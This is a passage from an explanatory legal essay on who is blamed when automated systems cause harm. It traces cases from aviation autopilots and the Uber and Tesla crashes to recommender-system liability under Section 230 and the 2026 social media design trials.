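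In July of that year an army fighter flying on autopilot at 220 miles per hour hit a small plane over Wauseon, Ohio, killing Walter Hyde, 23, and his passenger Joanne Kyle, 18. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals. He never saw the other plane, and learned that he had hit it only after returning to base. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), Judge Freed of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio held that people in charge of a plane "under robot control" had an "unavoidable" duty to keep a proper lookout. He awarded a total of $19,882.50, which the government, not the pilot, had to pay.

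Freed wrote as if the fighter itself had been careless, calling it "totally oblivious" to the danger and "wholly unmindful of its duty". This is close to the agent framing, but it didn't help the government, because he never treated the plane as a separate party that could be blamed.

American regulations now make the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and [...] the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. Elish and Hwang found that courts have consistently upheld this rule, even though autopilots do much of the flying. A pilot could also be at fault for leaving the autopilot off. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet. The court blamed the pilot rather than the air traffic controllers, partly because the autopilot would have corrected for the turbulence.

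Autopilot makers were harder to hold liable. After a passenger plane flew into a mountain, the plaintiffs in *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962) argued that the crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot with an unguarded switch. The autopilot's maker, Bendix, won because its equipment manual had warned about accidental operation. Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now very rarely win against autopilot makers, partly because a crash tends to destroy the evidence.

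The pilot's responsibility did not always protect airlines and manufacturers from liability. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), an autopilot malfunction threw a plane into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger. Mechanics had replaced one of its components the day before. A jury found for the airline, but a California appeals court reversed the verdict because the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. The manufacturer Piper lost another case because there was enough evidence that its autopilot had malfunctioned as the pilot disengaged it.

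### A driver who touched the dial

Courts applied a similar rule to cars. Radar caught Milton Packin going 69 miles per hour in a 50 zone in New Jersey. He said he had had his cruise control repaired that morning, had set it to 50, and had not looked at the speedometer until the car "took off". He argued that the device had been driving, not him. In *State v. Packin* (1969), the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court ruled that a motorist who entrusts his car to an automatic device "is 'driving' the vehicle" and cannot avoid his duties by delegating them to a machine.

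Packin relied on a Minnesota case in which a driver went through a flashing traffic signal because his brakes failed without warning. The New Jersey judges said that case was different because the driver had no opportunity to correct the fault, whereas Packin "had but to touch the brake". They therefore held him responsible partly because he could easily have taken back control, and not merely because he owned the machine or had switched it on. It is much less obvious that a driver can easily take back control when a system steers the car as well as maintaining its speed.

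### Why watching a machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with the hard parts. An operator who seldom has to act must still notice a rare failure, work out what went wrong, and do the machine's usual task by hand.

People are bad at noticing problems in a system that nearly always works, because attention tends to fade when little happens and they have little reason to keep checking. Practice also matters, but more for some skills than others, as the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues found in 2014 when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the plane reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a computer or recognising an instrument failure, and pilots who let their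 minds wander while the automation was flying did worse.

An autopilot also tends to hand back control at the worst moment, because it disconnects when conditions are beyond what it can handle. Under American guidance for certifying smaller planes, a pilot must still be able to recover from an autopilot malfunction after taking three seconds to react once they recognise it, or one second during manoeuvres and the approach to landing. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported either figure. Elish adds that an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time. This means that if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

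Motorists can take longer. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton timed 26 drivers in a simulator as they took over from an automated car on a motorway. The median was about four and a half seconds, in which a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 140 metres. It rose to about six seconds if the driver had been reading, and the slowest driver took more than 25. Nothing in the simulation was urgent, and in earlier experiments with emergencies the average was closer to three seconds. But a driver who takes the wheel quickly may still not have understood the situation.

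### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer dropped the protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling the plane.

One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled back on his stick and raised the nose. The plane began to stall, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilots never did so consistently, and the plane's design made their confusion worse. The two sticks were not linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing, and at one point they were pushing in opposite directions. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading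 and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

French accident investigators reported in 2012 that the frozen tubes had started the chain of events and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. They also identified problems with the crew's training and with the information the plane gave them. Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots and often mentioned only later that Airbus knew about the icing problem and that airlines had begun replacing the tubes, though this aircraft still had the old ones.

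The criminal case took much longer. In 2019 investigating magistrates dropped the charges against Airbus and Air France and attributed the crash to the crew. An appeals court revived the case in 2021, but the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court found some "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" between the companies' errors and the crash.

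On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reported that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum, which comes to less than 1,000 euros per victim. Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* explains that the judges thought the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with two known risks, the icing and inadequate pilot training. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

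The ruling moved the blame from the pilots to the organisations that had equipped and trained them. But the word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings, since a crew that recognised the stall early could have recovered. It is easier to defend if the judges meant that the pilots' mistakes were the predictable result of poor preparation.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator whose job was to supervise the car, was looking down until just before the impact. Early headlines were about the self-driving car, but Elish describes how quickly attention shifted to Vasquez after videos from inside and outside the car appeared. Within days the local police chief said that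 Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that charges against Vasquez were possible.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents but does not prosecute, spent 20 months on the case and found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it lost the history it needed to predict her path. Uber's developers had not programmed it to allow for pedestrians outside a crossing. They had also made it wait a second before any emergency manoeuvre, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever their software was driving. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

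The NTSB nevertheless determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and lack of adequate measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

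Prosecutors treated Uber and the driver differently. A county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in March 2019. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) reported two months later that the driver could still face a manslaughter charge. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, but nobody at the company had to defend its decisions in criminal court.

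Vasquez neglected a simple duty, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given one person a monotonous job that people predictably fail at, and it had removed a safeguard that might have worked when she failed.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Uber's operator was employed to supervise the car, but Tesla's drivers are ordinary customers. They are supposed to supervise the company's Autopilot system while it keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

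McGee settled with the victims, who then took Tesla to trial. The company argued that he alone was to blame because he had been looking for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control and braking. Tesla had successfully blamed a driver before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* mentions an earlier trial in which the jury cleared the company over a fatal crash involving a driver who had been drinking.

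Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims against Tesla go to a jury. She reasoned that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified that he "expected Autopilot to avoid the collision" (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed the claims that the car had a manufacturing defect and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented it, which left the jury to decide whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate.

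The plaintiffs said Tesla should have included three features: a block on using Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It adds that a car that brakes for obstacles beside the road may also brake when nothing is there and be hit from behind.

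That objection is reasonable for the braking feature but less convincing for the other two, because in 2017 General Motors had introduced a car whose hands-free system had a camera facing the driver and worked only on mapped motorways. Tesla could evidently have built something similar, though it might not have stopped McGee.

In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Benson & Bingham's *Would Recent Multi-million Dollar Verdict Against Tesla Happen in Nevada* gives the full compensatory damages as $129 million. Tesla owed only its share, about $42.6 million, which CBT News breaks down as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to almost $243 million.

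Jurors put most of the fault on the driver, but Tesla owes far more than a third of the damages because they thought its conduct deserved punishment as well. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that such an award has no legal basis when the driver was primarily responsible. But a percentage of fault measures a party's share in one accident, and a company with the smaller share may still have behaved badly enough to be punished. Whether Tesla did is a separate question, on which the Chamber stresses that the car met all the industry standards of its day.

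Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the $200 million punitive award to about $128 million if the judges count only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. If they count the whole $129 million, the award is already well below the limit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

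The result also depended on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, people who are mainly at fault for their own injuries cannot recover anything. If McGee had been injured, with losses of $10 million and the same division of fault, he would have received nothing in those states. Florida's rules in 2019 would have given him $3.3 million, but the state has since adopted a similar bar. A maker that persuades jurors to put just over half the blame on the driver can therefore avoid paying the driver anything.

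Few of these disputes reach a jury. In September 2026 Tesla settled a case over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S had hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on. The terms are confidential. According to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the judge had let the family pursue a claim that Tesla had misled drivers, partly through the name "Autopilot".

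### A name and a manual

In 1958 *Popular Science* described a Chrysler with cruise control as an "Auto-Pilot Car", and Tesla later named its driver-assistance system Autopilot. Tesla's manual tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. The name is accurate in one sense, since an aircraft's autopilot also needs supervision. But pilots train for years and learn what their equipment cannot do, while a motorist may know only the popular meaning of the word, which is a machine that takes over.

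The manual does little to correct drivers' misunderstandings. Bloom let the claim about warnings go to trial partly because drivers had to read the manual on the car's touchscreen and might have had trouble finding the risks in it. Bendix won in 1962 by pointing to its manual, but its customers were professionals.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over its advertising, and did not have to show that the name "Autopilot" had caused any particular crash. After a five-day hearing, an administrative judge ruled in December 2025 that the name was misleading and broke state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's view that Tesla was following "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity. The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of the company's licences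 to make and sell cars in the state.

The DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It put the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence permanently on hold and said it would suspend the company's dealer licence for a month unless Tesla dealt with the name "Autopilot" within 60 days, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla had stopped using the name to market its cars in California by 17 February 2026 and avoided any suspension. Tesla had already changed its use of "Full Self-Driving", the name of a more advanced system, to make clear that a driver must supervise it.

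The DMV's case dealt with Tesla's advertising, and the *Benavides* jury considered the design and the warnings. Neither case stopped Tesla from arguing to future juries that the driver was in charge.

### Britain's alternative

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes who is in charge while a car drives itself. Before a company can offer a self-driving feature, the government must authorise the vehicle, which has to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. An *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, must answer for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine that company, order it to fix problems, or withdraw the authorisation. Managers can be prosecuted for giving regulators false or misleading safety information.

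The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the feature is on, this person cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light, but remains responsible for other duties, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. If the car needs a human to take over, it must issue a *transition demand* and allow enough time to respond. The immunity ends when that time runs out. A driver in Packin's position would have a good defence if the car was authorised and had never issued a transition demand.

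Under a 2018 law, when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who does not have to wait while the companies argue over blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The 2024 Act also lets ministers reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles, and makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can drive itself.

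The Act does not help everyone who supervises a machine. Tesla's Autopilot requires constant attention, so someone using it in Britain would still have an ordinary driver's responsibility. A company can also avoid the new duties by selling its system as driver assistance instead of seeking authorisation. A short time limit for responding to a transition demand would bring back the problem that Eriksson and Stanton measured. The government aims to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested it.

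### Does a named human make the machine safer?

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits the early reactions to Air France 447 and Tempe well. It is less accurate about who finally paid or was punished. A pilot's employer usually pays the damages, the French court convicted two companies, and Tesla faces a bill that McGee does not. Tempe is the clearest match, since only the operator was convicted. (Judges do not always favour the machine, either: in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for the same accident.)

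Some operators also have more control than the idea assumes. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas crash in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. People can blame a driver for that without exaggerating his control, though a court might still ask whether the car should have allowed it.

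Defenders of the pilot-in-command rule can point out that flying has become much safer while the rule has been in force. Their explanation is plausible: somebody must be able to overrule a machine or a colleague without stopping to negotiate. When birds disabled both engines of a US Airways jet over New York in 2009, Captain Chesley Sullenberger took the controls, rejected the suggested runways and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The Air France cockpit shows the danger of having nobody clearly in control.

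But the safety record cannot show how much of the improvement came from the rule, because automation, engines, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Elish and Hwang attribute much of the gain in safety to automation. Airlines also learned that a captain's authority can be dangerous. In 1977 a KLM captain at Tenerife began his take-off without clearance, despite his crew's doubts, and 583 people died. Airlines later trained junior crew to challenge their captains.

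The argument is even weaker for cars. An airline captain has a co-pilot, regular simulator tests and, at cruising altitude, often several minutes to deal with a fault, while a motorist may have no training on the system and only a few seconds to react. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* warns that if courts must blame either the driver or the maker, makers have an incentive to leave the driver just enough control that courts will always blame the driver. For example, a company that required the driver to confirm each lane change would have evidence that a human had approved it, even if the driver had no time to check the next lane.

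## Recommender systems: is a system that chooses what people see a neutral tool?

A *recommender system* is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or accounts that each user sees. When a social media feed does harm, the company that runs it can blame the stranger who posted the material and the user who kept scrolling. The company usually built the recommender, so it is both maker and deployer. But American courts have often protected such companies, partly because judges saw the recommender as a "neutral tool" for passing on what other people had written.

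In the billing cases, courts treated the computer as a tool and held companies such as State Farm responsible, because their own people had set it up. People also set up recommenders, but a 1996 law gives platforms a defence that State Farm did not have.

### How a feed ranks posts

Most large recommenders work in four steps. Twitter, now X, published much of its code in 2023, so some of the numbers are public.

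1. The system gathers candidates. Twitter's picked about 1,500 posts for each user from hundreds of millions of recent ones, and on average about half came from accounts the user did not follow.
2. It predicts the user's response. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like, reply to or report each post.
3. It ranks the posts. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.
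4. It learns from the result. Whatever the user does next becomes training data for later predictions.

The company chooses the goal when it decides which responses to predict and, above all, when it sets their weights. In Twitter's published version, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a photo of a sunset and a 0.5 percent chance of replying to it. Leaving out the other responses, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.1175. An insulting post about a politician, with a 4 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply, scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.425, so it appears above the photo. If replies had a weight of 1, the photo would score 0.055 and the insult 0.05, so the photo would come first.

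Someone at the company decided that a reply was worth 27 times as much as a like, even though nobody there compared the photo with the insult. Facebook made a similar decision in 2017, when it gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. It later cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

Judges who call a recommender neutral usually mean that it applies the same formula to every post, which can be true even if the formula ranks insulting posts higher. They are usually not taking sides in the philosophers' dispute over whether technology is neutral.

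### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable as a publisher for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. CompuServe, a competitor that did not review what it carried, had won a similar case four years earlier. A company could therefore increase its legal risk by removing offensive posts.

Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not the service. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* explains that Section 230 also protects a service's decisions about moderating content.

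The protection does not cover information that the company helped create or develop. Courts therefore had to decide how much a company could do with other people's posts before it became partly responsible for them.

### How "neutral tools" became a legal test

Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for rooms. It required subscribers to state, using menus, their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and it used the answers to limit which listings people could see. Fair housing groups sued it for discrimination. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 did not protect the menus or the filtering that relied on them.

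The site also had a blank box for comments, where some people stated racial preferences. Section 230 did protect the company from claims over those comments, because it had not asked for such preferences. The court distinguished providing "neutral tools", which people might use unlawfully, from *material contribution*, which means helping to make the content unlawful. Under this test, a tool can be neutral without being impartial. An ordinary search engine favours some pages over others, but it counts as neutral because it does not require anyone to discriminate.

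Roommates.com lost the protection but still won the case, because the same court decided in 2012 that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.

In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied the test to recommendations. Wesley Greer had used a website called Experience Project to ask where he could buy heroin in Jacksonville, Florida. The site notified him by email when another user replied. Greer bought what he thought was heroin from that user and died because it contained fentanyl. His mother argued that the site had steered him towards drug discussions and dealers by recommending groups and sending notifications. The court held that these features were neutral tools for helping users communicate and that Section 230 barred her claims.

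That ruling extended the idea considerably, because Experience Project's software suggested groups that a user had not searched for, whereas Roommates.com's blank box did nothing until people typed in it.

In *Force v. Facebook*, decided the same year by the Second Circuit, victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives argued that Facebook had helped Hamas by recommending its posts and suggesting its supporters as friends. The majority replied that publishers have always arranged and distributed other people's material, and that Facebook was still acting as a publisher when it did this automatically and very well. Facebook's algorithms matched posts with users on the same kinds of factors, whatever the posts contained.

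Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. He agreed that Facebook was not liable for hosting Hamas's posts, but he did not think that recommending people to each other was publishing. He compared it to an acquaintance who reads everything an author has written, tells her that she would get on with another writer, and passes on that writer's photo and contact details. The acquaintance would be a matchmaker, but not the publisher of the other writer's books. Katzmann also thought that when Facebook suggested a friend, it was itself telling a particular user that they would like a particular person.

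His argument is strongest for friend suggestions, because no user had suggested that the two people meet. It is weaker for a ranked list of posts, since any publisher has to put something first. Even if he had persuaded his colleagues, the families would still have had to prove that the suggestions contributed to the attacks.

### "Agnostic" algorithms at the Supreme Court

In 2023, the US Supreme Court heard two cases about recommendations. In one, the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by Islamic State (ISIS) gunmen in Paris in 2015, had sued Google because YouTube recommended the group's videos. According to Insurance Journal (2022), Google described the recommender as a sidebar tool that queued videos based on user inputs such as browsing history. This description emphasizes the user's choices and omits Google's decision about how to use them.

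The justices repeatedly discussed "neutral tools" at the hearing. The journalist T.C. Sottek reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned the idea because some algorithms might favour one point of view over another. A government lawyer suggested that a recommendation might be the platform's "own conduct" even if it was not the platform's speech.

The Court never decided whether Section 230 covered YouTube's recommendations. It decided the other case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on different grounds. Relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub had accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of aiding and abetting terrorism. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that the recommendation algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", matching ISIS videos with likely viewers as they did any other content. The relatives lost because the Court held that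 the companies had not knowingly given the attack substantial help.

When the court in *Taamneh* called the algorithms "agnostic", it was deciding whether the platforms were complicit. A shop that sells knives to everyone is not an accomplice to a stabbing, but it may still be negligent if it sells them to children. The ruling therefore gives a platform little defense against a claim that it designed a recommender negligently.

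### Can a neutral tool have free speech?

In 2021, meanwhile, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited the right of large platforms to remove posts or ban users. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, fought the laws, arguing that the First Amendment protects choosing what to show in a feed as expression, just as it protects a newspaper editor's choices.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases before it back to the lower courts, but the majority largely agreed with NetChoice about feeds such as Facebook's main one. The majority said that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own standards to decide what content to include and in what order. It also said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online.

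Eight weeks later, the Third Circuit appeals court used that reasoning against a platform. Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's "For You" feed showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. A lower court dismissed her mother's lawsuit under Section 230, but in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) the appeals court revived most of it. The judges reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression, it is not information provided by someone else. The ruling described the recommendations as "TikTok's own expressive activity" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

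The court added that the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. TikTok would then have been more like a library that fetched what she asked for.

*Anderson* relies on a generous reading of *Moody*, because a feed that responds mainly to users' behaviour is close to the kind that the Supreme Court left undecided. The Third Circuit answered that TikTok's algorithm did not depend only on what users did, because it also used age and other information. Some Ninth Circuit judges took a similar view of *Moody* in *Doe v. Meta Platforms* in April 2026, according to AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* (*George Mason Law Review*, 2026) describes the conflict between *Force* and *Anderson* as a split between the appeals courts.

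Critics accuse the platforms of inconsistency for seeking immunity as companies that merely carry other people's speech while also seeking constitutional rights as editors who decide what is worth reading.

The platforms reasonably answer that Section 230 never required them to be neutral. Congress passed it so that companies could edit without becoming liable for everything they left up. Its definitions cover providers of "enabling tools" that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". An editor who prints a reader's letter makes an expressive choice, but the letter is still the reader's. Similarly, the First Amendment can protect a platform's choice of posts from government interference while Section 230 protects the platform from liability for what its users wrote. On this view, *Anderson* would leave Section 230 protecting almost nothing, since every publisher chooses what to publish.

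This answer fits the statute better than it fits how courts have applied it. The judges in *Dyroff* and *Force* relied on the neutrality of the algorithms to explain why the companies had not helped to develop the content. A company that benefits from that reasoning cannot easily say in another court that its feed expresses its own values. The comparison with letters also does not address Katzmann's objection, because a friend suggestion contains a message that no user wrote.

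Being an editor would also give the platforms less protection than they have now. A newspaper has free-speech rights and can still be liable for printing a libel in a reader's letter. (Chatbots raise a different difficulty, since the maker's own system writes the words, and Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for them.)

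### The 2026 trials over design

Lawyers for young users found a way to sue without resolving this argument. They said that features of Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat were harmful regardless of what anyone posted. These included infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so the page never ends, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. Thousands of such cases are pending, and judges picked a few to try first as tests.

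In the California cases, Meta argued before Judge Carolyn Kuhl that Section 230 applied because infinite scroll could harm someone only by leading her to content that others had posted. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl answered that a feature which "impelled a user to continue to consume" harmful content could itself be a cause of harm. She also rejected the comparison with an editor, because the features affected users regardless of what the posts contained. But which features count as publishing is disputed. Meta (2025) told the Ninth Circuit that a federal judge in a related case had correctly held that claims over the features treated it as a publisher.

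The first plaintiff to reach trial, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. During the trial, lawyers for the two sides argued about how far they could mention content. At one point the defence wanted to tell jurors about some of its "tools" without opening the door to criticism of them. Josh Autry, one of K.G.M.'s lawyers, replied that it made no difference whether you "crack a window or kick it down", according to MLex.

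*Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes Kuhl's instructions to the jurors that they could not hold a company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or for recommending it to K.G.M. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube asked whether the company was negligent in the platform's "design or operation", whether this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and whether the company should have warned users of a danger they would not recognise. Consistent with the instructions, the form contained no question about content.

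On 25 March 2026 the jury found against both companies and awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury assigned 70 percent of this to Meta and 30 percent to Google. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026) reports punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta's total was therefore $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million. One juror said, "We wanted them to feel it," according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

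Under the jury instructions, jurors could blame Instagram for never letting the feed end, but not for what the feed contained. This kept the recommender's central job, choosing which posts to show, out of the case, though many people took the verdict as a judgment on the companies' algorithms. The endless feed is hard to separate from its contents, because infinite scroll would hold few people's attention if the posts were chosen at random.

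Calvert says the jury found that content was not what harmed K.G.M., but the verdict form did not require that finding. A negligent design can be a substantial factor in the harm even if distressing posts or events at home also contributed. *The Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board pointed out that K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child, which is a reason to doubt how much of her illness the apps caused.

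*The Washington Post*'s editorial board defended the companies by arguing, in a passage Calvert quotes, that social media platforms are "tools" which, unlike cigarettes, have great social value "when used correctly". That wording moves responsibility towards the user, who in this case was a child when she started. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky made a better objection, that novels and television series also use cliffhangers to keep people coming back. Anyone who wants to hold Instagram liable for being hard to put down therefore has to explain how it differs from a thriller, and one possible answer is that a thriller ends and does not adjust itself to each reader.

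On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal, she reasoned that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and that she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies appealed in July. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that Meta called the plaintiffs' theory an attempt to get round both Section 230 and the First Amendment. In August, Meta asked the US Supreme Court to review the scope of Section 230 in a separate case from Nevada (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

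The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay far more, $375 million. According to Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026), the jury found that Meta had deceived consumers about how safe its platforms were for children, and the money was a civil penalty under the state's Unfair Practices Act. Section 230 is a poor defence to such a claim because a company's statements about its own product are its own speech.

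Most of the later cases settled. In May, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal case brought by a school district, and the next is due for trial in January 2027, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026). Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled in the autumn with two teenagers whose cases were next in Los Angeles, and that Snap reached a deal during jury selection.

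The largest settlement came in August, in the second week of a federal trial that a group of states had brought against Meta. Meta agreed to pay 51 states and territories at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if competitors adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The deal, which needed a court's approval, would limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent agreed to more. It would also let them choose a feed that is not personalised, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The Los Angeles jury could not have ordered this change to the recommender.

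Eric Goldman, a law professor who studies Section 230, argues in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* that redesigning social media may help some victims while harming communities that depend on it and have no voice in these trials.

### Europe regulates the recommender directly

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, also protects platforms from liability for users' posts, but less generously. A platform loses the protection if it knows that a post is illegal and does not remove it quickly. The protection is meant for neutral services, so a company cannot rely on it if it takes an "active role" that gives it knowledge or control of the content. However, the EU's highest court held in 2021, under the earlier rules, that recommending videos automatically did not by itself mean that YouTube knew about particular illegal videos.

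The greater difference from American law is that the Act imposes duties on recommenders whether or not they have injured anyone. All but the smallest platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use, and any options users have to change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

- They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, such as a feed in order of time.
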